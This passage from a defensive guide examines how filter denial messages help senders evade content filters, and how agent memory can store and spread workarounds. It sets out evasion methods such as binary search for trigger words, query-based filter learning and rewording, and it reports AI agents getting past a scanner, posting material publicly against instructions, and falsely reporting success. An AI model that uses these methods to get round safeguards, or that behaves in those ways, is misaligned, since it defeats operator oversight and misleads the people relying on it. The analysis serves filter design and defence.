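| SkillSpector, fixed rules and code analysis | 47 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 100 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96 | 70 | 76 | 98 | 28 |
| Skill Vetter (run in the Hermes agent) | 98 | 2 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| SkillSentry | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 76 |

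SkillSpector's 100% in the last column means little, because it also flagged 80% of the clean skills in that test. SkillSentry flagged between 0% and 18% of clean skills, depending on the test.

SkillSentry's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 92.95% across the four rewriting methods. Li and colleagues compare this with 80.07% for the strongest competitor, but they picked the strongest competitor separately for each method. The best single competitor, Cisco's scanner with a language model, averaged about 71%.

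The ordinary and rewritten skills come from different collections, so the table doesn't compare the same skills before and after rewriting. It also gives no confidence intervals. The rewriting methods change how a package looks to a reader. A skill that recognised the simulated environment and behaved well inside it would be a different and probably harder test. SkillSentry is also slow. On one benchmark it took about two minutes per skill, while the other scanners took between 2 and 51 seconds. That may be acceptable for a package that someone installs once, but hardly for every outgoing email.

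Comparing runs with and without the skill deals with the problem Falco had. When Li and colleagues removed this comparison, the average false alarm rate on two benchmarks rose from about 3% to 10%, because the system flagged the skill for behavior that the task or the agent would have produced anyway.

### Limit what may happen, who may do it and what a field may contain

A rule can check effects or permissions instead of wording. For example, the company could let staff with access to Heron files send outside email only to approved addresses. The supplier's address is presumably approved, so the employee could use the word "Heron" when she writes to him. The colleague in facilities has no access to the files, so her email about the carp would go through. But the rule would block the employee's email to her dentist, so the company would need a quick way to approve addresses, or she would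 use her private account.

A rule can also list the allowed forms of an input instead of the forbidden ones. *WAPP* (2026) describes a test of this on a web application firewall, a content filter that inspects requests to a website. The firewall ran the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of attack signatures. At the recommended setting, it blocked all five standard attacks, but five of eleven variants got through.

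They sent each of these five to a search field that accepted only letters, digits and spaces, and to a page field that accepted only a whole number. These limits blocked all ten requests, even when the signature rules were set so loosely that those rules blocked none. The harmless inputs "apple juice" and "2" still worked. Each attack needed a character that the field didn't allow, so the limits could block it without detecting that it was an attack. Ten requests to two fields can't support a general catch rate, but the reason for the result applies to any field with a narrow legitimate use.

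Free text has no such narrow form. The system in *WAPP* learned each field's limits from past traffic and allowed a special character only if it appeared in at least 90% of the values. For a comment field, this excluded the comma and the exclamation mark, so the rule rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" The system blocked 39 of 50 legitimate comments in one test, and 38 of 50 legitimate usernames on another site. An operator can relax such limits one character at a time. Lowering the threshold to 10% eliminated the false blocks in a separate sample of 43 usernames, and the rule still stopped all 13 attacks.

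Learning the limits from live traffic also lets attackers change them. When 0.5% of the requests used to learn the rule for the username field were malicious, and nothing filtered them out, the rule let through half of the test attacks on average. At 1%, it let through all of them. Writing the limits by hand avoids this risk.

A limit also has to apply to every request. On one test site, 12 of 100 attacks got through because they changed the web address so much that the request no longer matched any field's rule. By default, the filter should therefore block anything that no rule covers.

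The Heron company could use the same approach for requests to suppliers. Its employee wants a quote for 400 housings by May, and could request it on a form with fields for a catalogue part number, a quantity and a date. The form would have no field for a codename or nickname. Two people who had agreed on a code could still hide a message in the quantity, but the form would prevent the casual disclosures that the word list keeps missing.

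### When disclosing a rule costs little

An operator can find the rules that need replacing by asking what a sender would do if she knew exactly what each rule checks. If she could satisfy a rule just by changing her wording, it needs replacing.

| What the rule checks | What a sender who knows this can do | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mail contains a listed codename | Use another name | Staff with access to the project can write only to approved outside addresses |
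| Whether a mail contains a card number | Write the number in another form | Staff can see only the last four digits of any card |
| Whether an agent's command contains a word for deletion | Use another command with the same effect | The agent's account can read files but not change them |
| Whether a prompt asks for the system prompt | Ask in other words | The system prompt contains no secrets |

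The same question shows how much a denial can safely disclose. Disclosing a condition carries little risk when rewording alone can't satisfy it. If the filter replies "Blocked: this address isn't approved for Heron staff", the employee knows what is wrong and whom to ask. An attacker learns the same thing, but rewriting the mail won't get the address approved.

A condition can look factual and still depend on text that an attacker controls. In the rent example from Man and colleagues, the guardrail required a second transaction record. The attacker couldn't supply that record by rephrasing the request, but could forge it. The operator therefore has to know who can write to the source that a rule relies on. The list of approved addresses must be stored where neither the sender nor the agent can edit it.

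Even then, disclosure carries some risk. An attacker who learns about the list may try to talk the project office into adding an address, or take over the account of an approved supplier. If the suppliers' identities are secret, a sender can try addresses one by one to see which the filter accepts, as she could with the codenames. An approved supplier can also forward the mail to anyone.

### How far semantic classifiers help

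A semantic classifier catches some rewordings that no pattern covers. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined patterns with a small trained classifier to screen user input. (A RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, chatbot looks up documents before it answers.) Two further layers marked retrieved text as less trustworthy than the operator's instructions and checked the chatbot's answers.

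On three models from 2023 and 2024, the average attack success rate was 71.4% without any defence, 44.2% with only input screening and 11.3% with all three layers. The input classifier caught about 72% of attacks while flagging about 5% of harmless queries.

Ahmed and colleagues then looked at the 32 attacks that still succeeded. Twelve of them (37.5%) used novel phrasing that neither the patterns nor the classifier recognised. Another eight hid an implicit instruction in a retrieved document, seven caused only a slight departure from the chatbot's assigned role, and five spread the attack over several turns. The twelve that used novel phrasing are about 4% of all 284 attacks in the test set. With only 32 failures, the true share of failures that use novel phrasing could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 55%.

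The test attacks came from public benchmarks, an expert, and rewordings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People reviewed the rewordings and rejected any that had materially lost their harmful intent, which is a better check than Maiorano's sample of 15. But the paper's three sources total 2,240 attacks, while its dataset table lists 2,840. The dataset description also doesn't mention keeping all rewordings of an attack together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If versions of the same attack were in both sets, the classifier's results would look better than they should.

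No attacker in this test read a denial and tried again, so the twelve novel phrasings got through without any search. A semantic classifier blocks texts that score above a threshold, and the sender can change the score by rewording. Unless the classifier is perfect, some texts with the forbidden meaning will score below the threshold, and she can search for one by trying repeatedly. A denial such as "Blocked: judged confidential" helps her less than "matched 'Heron'", but it still helps, because she can satisfy the rule by rewording alone.

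Scanners that use language models to read skills can still miss most malicious skills that have been reworded. Skill Vetter caught 98% of ordinary malicious skills but no more than 22% after any of the four kinds of rewriting. Cisco's model-based scanner did much better on three of them but caught only 28% on the fourth.

SkillSentry also depends partly on wording. It observes a skill's effects, but a language model judges whether they exceed what the skill's description advertises, and the skill's author writes that description. A skill can't gain authority just by requesting more permissions, but an author who calls a data-stealing skill a "backup tool" at least gives it a reason to copy files elsewhere. When Li and colleagues tried different language models in the system, its F1 on one benchmark ranged from about 82% to 96%. They attribute the variation mainly to how the models interpreted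 what a skill is allowed to do.

Some policies require a judgment of meaning. A forum that forbids threats can't replace its classifier with a permission or a number field, because the harm is in what people write to each other. For a filter like this, the operator has to decide how much each denial should disclose.

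## Estimate how much each denial shortens the search

An operator choosing between denial messages can count how many further tests each one would save the sender. A slightly longer version of the employee's mail reads: "The Heron prototype ships in May. Please quote for 400 housings and confirm the delivery date." One of its 16 words triggers the block. The employee learns which word at once if the reply quotes the match, and can find it with four more tests if the reply is just "Blocked".

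1. She sends only the first eight words. The filter blocks them, so the trigger is one of the eight.
2. She sends "The Heron prototype ships", and the filter blocks it.
3. She sends "The Heron", and the filter blocks that too.
4. She sends "The", which gets through. The trigger must be "Heron".

Each test halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Removing one word at a time would take about eight tests on average and 15 at worst.

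If a sender can tell $r$ different replies apart, $t$ tests can distinguish at most $r^t$ possibilities. When the only replies are "blocked" and "delivered", no method is guaranteed to find one word among 16 in fewer than four tests. A leak such as a difference in response time can raise $r$ to 3, and then three tests might be enough, because $3^3 = 27$, which is more than 16.

Naming the category saves just as many tests here, because the mail contains only one project name. In a mail with four possible project names, the employee would need two tests.

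### What the count takes for granted

The count of four holds only if a single word triggers the block by itself and the filter always treats the same text the same way. The employee must also be able to see whether each fragment arrives, for instance by sending it to her private address, and nobody must stop her after the second odd mail. The four tests show her only which word to replace, so she still has to think of a substitute that the supplier will understand.

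Halving can fail if the rule is more complicated. Suppose the filter blocks only mails that contain both "Heron" and "prototype". "The Heron" now gets through, so she looks for the trigger in "prototype ships". "Prototype" also gets through, and she wrongly concludes that the trigger is "ships".

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a method for this case. The sender removes one word at a time from the blocked mail, putting it back before trying the next. The mail gets through exactly when the missing word is one the rule requires. This takes $n$ tests for a mail of $n$ words, so 16 here. If the rule instead blocks any mail that contains at least one of several words, she starts from a mail that passes and adds words to it.

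The count also depends on how many candidates fit into one test. Suppose the codename is one of 1,024 bird names. A sender who puts 512 of them into one mail, then 256, and so on, finds it in ten tests. If she has to use a form that accepts one name at a time, each failure rules out only one bird, and she may need 1,023 tests. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves that no method can avoid this worst case when each question can eliminate only one possibility. An operator can therefore make guessing much slower by limiting how many candidates a sender can test at once. (A mail that lists 512 birds should be easy to notice anyway.)

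Angluin also points out an exception. Suppose the questioner proposes a set and asks whether it includes everything the rule covers, and each "no" comes with an example that the set left out. A single "no" then reveals the secret, because the secret is the only possible example. A denial that adds "we block names such as Heron" has the same effect.

### Learning the whole rule

A sender who wanted to predict every decision would have to learn the rule itself. A standard regular expression is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that reads a text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. An automaton that scans for `[Hh]erons?` needs six states. One is for when no match has begun, four are for the partial matches "H", "He", "Her" and "Hero", and the last is for when it has found "Heron".

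In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns any finite automaton exactly, using two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner submits a text and asks whether the automaton accepts it. For a content filter, this means sending the text and seeing whether the filter blocks it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete model of the automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a text that the model and the automaton treat differently. The algorithm builds a model from the membership answers and uses each counterexample to find a state that the model lacks.

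With a later improvement, an automaton with $m$ states and an alphabet of $k$ characters takes at most $m$ equivalence queries and about

$$m^2(k+1) + m \log_2 n$$

membership queries, where $n$ is the length of the longest counterexample. With six states and 92 characters, that is about 3,400 for the Heron rule. The employee needed four tests to find her trigger word, so finding out what to change can be far cheaper than learning the rule.

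The algorithm needs both kinds of question. Testing texts isn't enough, because however many a sender has tried, the filter might have another pattern that none of them matched. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn finite automata exactly from equivalence queries alone. No real filter answers equivalence queries, which would show a sender whether her model of it is correct.

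Angluin's 1988 paper suggests checking the model against randomly drawn texts instead. If the model is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of such texts, the chance that it agrees with the rule on all $q$ texts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. After 300 agreements, a sender can be about 95% confident that the model is wrong on no more than 1% of texts. But this guarantee is nearly useless for a secret codename, because a model that blocks nothing would agree with the Heron filter on almost all ordinary mail.

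*Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) describes a substitute that is more useful to auditors who can't see a filter's code. The auditor supplies a grammar, a set of rules that generates the attack texts of interest. The algorithm then sends a text from the grammar that its current model of the filter would allow. If the filter blocks the text, the algorithm can use it as a counterexample to improve its model. If the text gets through, the auditor has found a gap. Each equivalence query therefore takes a single request.

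Argyros and colleagues also reduced the number of membership queries by letting the model use one transition for "any character except these" instead of dozens. They tested this on 15 regular-expression filters from real web application firewalls, each filter having between 7 and 179 states. They report that the new method needed on average 15 times fewer queries than the traditional one. When the grammar contained no text that the filter missed, the method recovered about 90% of the filter's states. It also found gaps in live installations of two firewalls, ModSecurity and PHPIDS, even though both had detection components besides regular expressions.

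The method can try only texts that the grammar generates, so it doesn't invent new kinds of attack. It can also miss a rule that responds to one particular hidden string, since finding that string may take an exponential number of queries. An operator who has the patterns can compute directly, without sending any requests, whether the grammar generates a text that the patterns would allow.

### Finding one wording that passes

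Lowd and Meek studied a spammer whose ideal advertisement the filter blocks. He wants a version that passes with the fewest changed words, and doesn't care about learning the filter's rule. He can send unlimited test messages, and he knows which words he can change and how much each change would hurt the advertisement. He starts with one blocked message and one that passes.

Lowd and Meek mainly studied linear classifiers, which were common in spam filters. Such a classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer starts from a message that passes and makes it more like his advertisement. At each step he either removes one difference between the two or replaces two differences with a single new one, and he keeps the result only if it still passes. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such step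 is left, his message has at most twice as many differences from the advertisement as the closest message that passes.

Yet they also prove that determining whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method always works. So a sender can efficiently come close to the smallest change that evades the filter without learning which words matter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this result to a broader family of classifiers, again without requiring the sender to reconstruct the boundary between blocked and allowed texts.

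Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters that were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave only yes/no answers. When the spammer could choose from 1,000 words, the median search took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 queries for one filter and 261,000 for the other, and the longest search took about 6.5 million. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a word that changed the decision, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

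A limit of a few dozen queries would stop this particular search, but evading a filter may take far fewer than 9,000. The algorithm searched for a nearly optimal disguise, while a real spammer might accept the first one that works. Lowd and Meek also designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries, and they write that knowledge of the subject can reduce the number considerably.

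Some rules resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that allows exactly two texts. A sender who knows one and wants the other can only guess, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a good argument for listing the allowed forms of an input when the input is narrow enough.

### Why an explanation discloses more than a verdict

A linear filter also shows how much an explanation can add. Suppose that a filter gives "Heron" a weight of 5, "prototype" 2 and "May" 1, and blocks a mail whose total is above 4. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if the mail contains the respective word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

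$$f(x) = 5x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3.$$

A mail with all three words scores 8. If the reply is only "Blocked", the employee learns that the total is too high. If the reply includes the score, she can find all three weights by sending three mails with one word each. But suppose the reply includes the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each input:

$$\nabla f(x) = (5, 2, 1).$$

These are the weights, and she has them after one mail. If the filter's vocabulary had 10,000 words, she would need 10,000 scores but still only one gradient, because the gradient of any linear function $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle$ is its list of weights $w$. The gradient doesn't include the threshold, but she can use it to choose which word to replace first.

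Few filters would send a gradient to a user. A more likely message is "Heron +5, prototype +2, May +1", which gives weights only for words in the mail, so a sender can get more weights by writing a longer mail.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) measured how much gradients reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct an image classifier. A one-layer model that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels took one query with a gradient, compared with 784 without. For a larger network on the same task, reaching 95% accuracy took 10 queries instead of 1,000. For two much deeper networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

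They also tried smoothing the explanation by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered inputs, a common way to make explanations easier to read. This made practically no difference to the reconstruction, so an operator shouldn't assume that a smoothed or approximate explanation is safe.

These ratios don't transfer directly to denial messages. Even without gradients, the attacker in these experiments received the model's numerical output rather than just a yes or no. The explanations were lists of numbers, and the attacks didn't involve rewording text. For a content filter, the linear case is the best guide to why one explanation can replace many verdicts.

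Another kind of explanation is the counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different decision. Counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, and *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows how to use this to reconstruct a model more effectively than by treating them as ordinary labelled examples. A content filter gives a counterfactual when it replies "this mail would pass without the word Heron". The employee doesn't have to reconstruct the filter, because the reply describes a mail that passes.

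### More attempts and better attempts

When a sender tries many different rewordings, it is often easier to estimate the chance that one of them works than to count the possible rules. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. All of $N$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
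|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

A limit on attempts reduces $N$, though an attacker may continue in another session or from another account. Denial feedback can raise $p$, because an attacker who knows what triggered the block wastes fewer attempts. At $p = 2\%$, cutting the limit from 100 attempts to 10 lowers the attacker's chance of success from 87% to 18%. If a more detailed denial message then raises $p$ to 10%, the chance goes back up to 65%, the same as about 52 attempts at 2%.

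An adaptive attacker's chances change along the way, so a more accurate formula gives each attempt its own probability, conditional on the earlier ones having failed:

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N).$$

If the first attempt has a 2% chance of getting past the filter and each denial adds two percentage points, the tenth attempt has a 20% chance, and the attacker succeeds within ten attempts about 69% of the time. These increases are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones for each filter and message.

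The simple formula can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose one request in fifty gets through in any wording and the other 49 never do. The average chance per attempt is 2%, but a hundred attempts at the same request still have a 2% chance of success, not the 87% the formula gives. An operator should therefore estimate $p$ separately for each kind of request. The formula also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, and a defender can make this harder by planting false ones.

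Small tests give little information about a small $p$. If an operator tries 50 independent rewordings and the filter blocks them all, the true chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### Where the theory stops

An attacker can ask a language model to propose rewordings. The model doesn't need to recover the rule, so the number of queries that exact learning requires can't be used to estimate how many this attack needs. In Maiorano's test, a model reworded templates that the scanner had caught, and most of the rewordings got through, although the model never saw a denial.

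Unlike the learners in the theory, a language model starts with information about synonyms and about which words someone is likely to put on a list. Angluin's worst cases involve a secret that could equally well be any string, but real codenames and patterns are much easier to guess.

The positive results still show that a patient attacker can evade a filter that meets Lowd and Meek's assumptions using only yes/no answers, and a language model may well do it faster. But they measure how far a mail has changed by counting changed words, which is a poor measure of how much meaning it has lost. A complete rewrite may still tell the supplier everything, and changing one word can make the mail useless to him. An operator therefore can't calculate from these theorems how many attempts a language model needs to find a wording that passes the filter and keeps its meaning, and has to measure it instead.

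The theorems also assume that the filter stays the same during the search. Lowd and Meek ask, but do not answer, whether knowledge that defeats a frequently retrained spam filter today will still be useful tomorrow.

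## Trace what is carried from one session to the next

Carry-over is knowledge from earlier denials that a sender can use in a later session. The Heron filter resets its count of blocks at midnight, but the employee still knows everything she has learned, including how many blocks she can get in a day before the filter delays her mail.

Limits on how many times an agent can be blocked can leave the same gap. Anthropic describes Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks as covering only one session. If an agent with a limit like this also has a memory file, it could start the next session with its count reset to zero and notes on all twenty blocks.

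### The same 25 attempts, with and without notes

Suppose a filter allows five attempts per session, and an attacker uses five sessions. If each of the 25 attempts has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, even without improving from one attempt to the next.

If the attacker keeps notes that add two percentage points to the chance of success per attempt in each new session, the overall chance rises to 79%.

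| Session | Chance per attempt without notes | Success so far | Chance per attempt with notes | Success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% | 6% | 46% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 40% | 10% | 79% |

Without notes, the attacker would need about 77 attempts to reach 79%, so carry-over is worth roughly ten extra sessions here.

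These numbers are invented. A real attacker's chances might rise faster, or stop rising after the first session. Man and colleagues trained their guardrail against an attacker that kept a digest of earlier attempts. But the attempts in their main test were independent, so that test didn't measure how much carry-over helps an attacker.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

A community can retain what its members learn from denials. Instagram banned searches for some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from these communities from 2011 to 2014. Users had adopted altered spellings of the moderated tags, and the spellings became more complex over time. Communities that used them showed 15–30% more participation and support.

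*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of the study, reports that posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than the wider community did. The summary's full title adds that banning words "makes it worse", but the study can't establish that because it only observed what people posted. The most committed users may have been the most likely to switch tags, which would produce the same differences.

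Users could find a spelling that worked without an explanation from Instagram. If a search for a popular tag returned nothing, they could infer that Instagram had banned it, and another search would show whether the ban covered an altered spelling. They could then share the discovery by posting under the new tag.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examines the spellings in over two million posts. Variation became more frequent over time, and newcomers adopted the most heavily altered forms. A newcomer could so use the community's experience with bans without ever having run into one. Some of this variation probably had nothing to do with evasion, since unusual spelling also sets a community apart from outsiders.

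People also look for signs of moderation when a platform shadow-bans them, meaning it reduces their visibility without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey on how users diagnosed their own shadow bans, in which 44% pointed to a drop in engagement and 42% had checked their visibility from a second account. Such conclusions can be wrong, because a post may do badly for ordinary reasons, but a false theory about the filter can spread through a community as easily as a true one.

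A later study, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), tested seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, altered to different degrees. Heavier alteration made the text harder to detect but also harder to understand, which is a drawback for people who use coded language. The study had no human readers, and a community that already shares a code would presumably lose less of the meaning than a model with no prior exposure to it.

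Coded terms are common on at least some platforms. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), researchers annotated 1,755 potentially harmful teen videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai and found such terms in the text of at least 11.05% of them. The figure doesn't show how the creators learned the terms or whether a denial prompted anyone to use them.

Banning the new terms has limits too. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which users replace each banned variant with another, or adopt an ordinary term that the platform can't ban without also blocking innocent posts. Likewise, if the Heron company banned "the bird project", it would also block innocent messages about the firm that puts up nesting boxes.

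The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations on the results page. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, though people could also find the harmful posts more easily.

### How a denial gets into an agent's memory

Many agents now save lessons from past tasks. A denial can become one of these lessons without anyone intending it:

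1. The guardrail blocks a tool call and returns the denial as the result.
2. The denial enters the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step, and influences the rest of the session.
3. After the task, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short list of lessons.
4. The memory system saves the list and puts it into the agent's prompt when a similar task comes up.

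*DAEDALUS* (2026), a paper on building agent memory, includes a prompt for the third step. The summarising model receives the task, the outcome and the record of the attempt, and writes "discrete, actionable lessons" for the agent's next attempt. *Organon* (2026) describes a scientific discovery system in which every worker agent receives a set of curated lessons, so what one agent learns can reach all the others.

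Suppose the Heron company has an agent that requests quotes from suppliers. The filter blocks its first mail, so it tries a nickname, which gets through. Later it discovers that the company has a form for such requests. The summarising model might save either of these lessons:

- "The mail filter blocks 'Heron'. Write 'the bird project' instead."
- "Use the supplier form to request quotes."

Both are accurate and actionable. But the lesson about the nickname would teach every agent that reads it to evade the filter.

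The prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) has a rule against recording a failure just because an appropriate action got an unhelpful response, which might keep a false block from becoming a lesson. But the same prompt calls for lessons about successful error recovery, and a rewording that gets past a filter could easily look like a successful recovery.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks kept trying after a scanner blocked it, and found a way around it. This happened within a single task, but an agent that saved such a workaround could use it from the start of its next session.

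### Old policies that agents still follow

A lesson can stay in memory after the rule behind it has changed. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this with policies rather than denials in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement, asked each system an ordinary question, and gave the retrieved text to an agent that had to choose an action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one prohibited this.

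Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the new one, even though each had marked it as no longer valid. In 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), agents then took the action that the new policy prohibited. mem0 returned the old policy only because the researchers had switched off a filter that is on by default. With the filter on, the agents took no prohibited actions.

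Telling the agents to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was the old one. Filtering out invalid records before the agents read them lowered the rate to zero on both systems.

But the filter didn't catch conclusions that an agent had drawn from the old policy. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers saved decisions that agents had made under the old policy as new records. These records carried no mark, so the filter let them through, and later agents took the prohibited action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs. Graphiti's normal process saved only 43 of 358 such decisions, and the rate of prohibited actions was then between 7.5% and 12.8%.

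A second opinion from another agent didn't help much either. The reviewing agent consulted the same memory with its own question and didn't see the first agent's proposal. In runs where the first agent chose the prohibited action, the reviewer also chose it 96.3% of the time.

Shen and colleagues did not study denials, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will act on an old lesson about a filter, but their test shows why deleting the original record may not be enough. If the Heron company deletes the denial that quoted "Heron", the lesson about the nickname will remain and look like any other note.

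An outdated lesson can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose the filter blocks an email about the heron in the office pond, and a facilities agent saves the lesson "Don't email contractors about the pond." The company fixes the rule a week later, but the agent never tries again, so it never learns that the filter now allows these emails.

### Follow one denial through the system

To find out where denials end up, a tester can use the invented codename "Quillfeather" from the earlier audit.

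1. Put "Quillfeather" and a unique reference number into a harmless task, and run it once by hand and once through each agent. The different numbers show which run a copy came from.
2. Right after each block, search for the word and the number in every place listed below.
3. End the session, wait for any nightly summaries or backups to run, and search again.
4. Give the same task to a new session, and to another agent that shares the memory. Note whether it avoids the word, replaces it or mentions a block. This can reveal a lesson that paraphrases the denial and contains neither search term.
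5. For each copy, record who can read it, what copies it further, and when the system deletes it.
6. Delete the copies and repeat step 4. If the agent still avoids the word, there is probably a copy that the search missed.

An agent might avoid an odd word by chance, so steps 4 and 6 need several runs, plus some by an agent with no memory of the test.

| Place | What it may contain | Who may read it later |
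|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The denial and every attempt around it | The agent, if someone resumes the session |
| On-screen notices and lists of recent blocks | The reason | The user, and anyone who sees a screenshot |
| The agent's memory file | A lesson, often without the original wording | The same agent in later sessions |
| Shared memory | Lessons and reports of attempts | Other agents, including reviewers |
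| Monitoring logs and backups | The request, the denial and the agent's comments | Operations staff, and agents that read logs to diagnose faults |
| Support tickets, chats and internal guides | Pasted denials and tips from colleagues | Most of the company |
| The sender's own notes | Anything the sender saw | The sender, and anyone the sender tells |

One software update can add several of these copies. According to Anthropic's release notes, one version of Claude Code added denial reasons to the transcript, the on-screen notice and the list of recent denials. It also began logging the model's responses for customers who already logged prompts, unless they changed a setting. Operators should repeat the search after each update.

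In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

The operator can't inspect or delete an outsider's notes, and may take down a public copy too late. OpenAI's internal model posted a training technique on a public site against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and a model from Anthropic later used the technique and credited the post.

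### Decide what to keep and for how long

The operator can keep denial details out of an agent's long-term memory, and it's best to remove them before the summarising model reads the transcript. Afterwards they may be ordinary sentences that no program can reliably pick out. If only the denial is removed, the agent can still learn the trick from a blocked mail followed by a successful one that uses a nickname. The application should therefore label each denial when it arrives, then leave the denial, the blocked action and any reworded version of that action out of what the summarising model reads. The operator's log can keep the full record.

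Honest users lose time because their agents keep running into the same false block. If the block takes two minutes to resolve and the company's agents encounter it 30 times a week, that's an hour a week until someone fixes the rule.

Leaving out all failures would hurt the agent's performance more. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that agents did better with memories from failed runs alone than from successful runs alone, and best with both. But when the memory held lessons without their evidence, lessons from failed runs alone also caused the most regression, 9.3% on one benchmark and 9.4% on the other. The paper recommends keeping failed runs together with their evidence. Keeping the evidence for a denial would give the agent the details back, so the operator could instead store a reference number that points to the protected log. The agent then can't check the lesson itself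 and has to ask a person.

It is safer for an agent to remember the permitted alternative. An entry such as "Use the supplier form to request quotes" helps an honest agent and reveals little about the filter. Someone at the company should write or approve these entries, because an agent that has just got past the filter with a nickname may save the nickname as the permitted alternative. Each entry also has to state which tasks it covers, or an agent might try to use the form for a complaint. Users may have to wait for an approved entry, and an unusual request may not have one. They also don't learn the reason for the rule, which makes mistakes harder for them to notice and report.

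Every entry about a filter should have an expiry date no later than the next planned review of the rule. The memory system has to check the date each time an agent reads the entry, because Shen and colleagues showed that marking a record as invalid doesn't necessarily stop an agent from receiving it. Lessons based on an entry should expire with it, which requires a record of where each lesson came from. Honest agents then have to relearn some things, and if the rule hasn't changed, they may run into a block that the old entry would have helped them avoid.

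The three measures above apply only to memory that the operator controls. To make an outside attacker's notes less useful, the operator has to change the rule. In the five-session example, suppose the company changes an exposed rule after the third session, and the attacker's chance per attempt falls back to 2% in the fourth, then rises to 4% in the fifth. The overall chance of success is then 60% instead of 79%.

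Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the old notes are worthless under the new rule. If the company renames the project "Bittern" and puts the new name on the word list, the employee no longer knows which name the filter blocks. But she still knows that the filter matches words and that nicknames work, so she'll probably use a nickname in her first mail. A rule that allows Heron staff to write only to approved addresses would make that knowledge much less useful.

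Changing a rule also makes honest users' knowledge out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with six models that used simple calendar, task and mail services. After an agent completed one task, the researchers changed a detail, such as a field name, without announcing it, and the agent attempted a second task of the same kind. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in all of them, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

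Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49% of tasks, compared with 88–100% for agents with no experience. Agents with experience looked up the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent ended by reporting success.

The services in this experiment accepted outdated requests without returning an error, whereas a filter that blocks an outdated request sends a denial. The experiment is therefore closest to cases where no denial arrives, such as the agent that has stopped writing about the pond.

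Announcing the change barely helped in the experiment. Having agents check the result of each action helped, but took more than twice as many model calls. When an operator changes a filter rule, it takes less work to replace the affected lessons with the new permitted alternative at the same time. People need the new instructions too, and if the company renames its project, some of them will keep writing "Heron" for months.

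## Write a denial that helps honest users more than attackers

When the Heron filter blocks an email, it has to send a message back. Ideally, that message would help the employee get her quote and the colleague get rid of her heron, without helping anyone leak project information. Man and colleagues tested how close a guardrail can come to this when an attacker reads every message it sends.

### Who can change what

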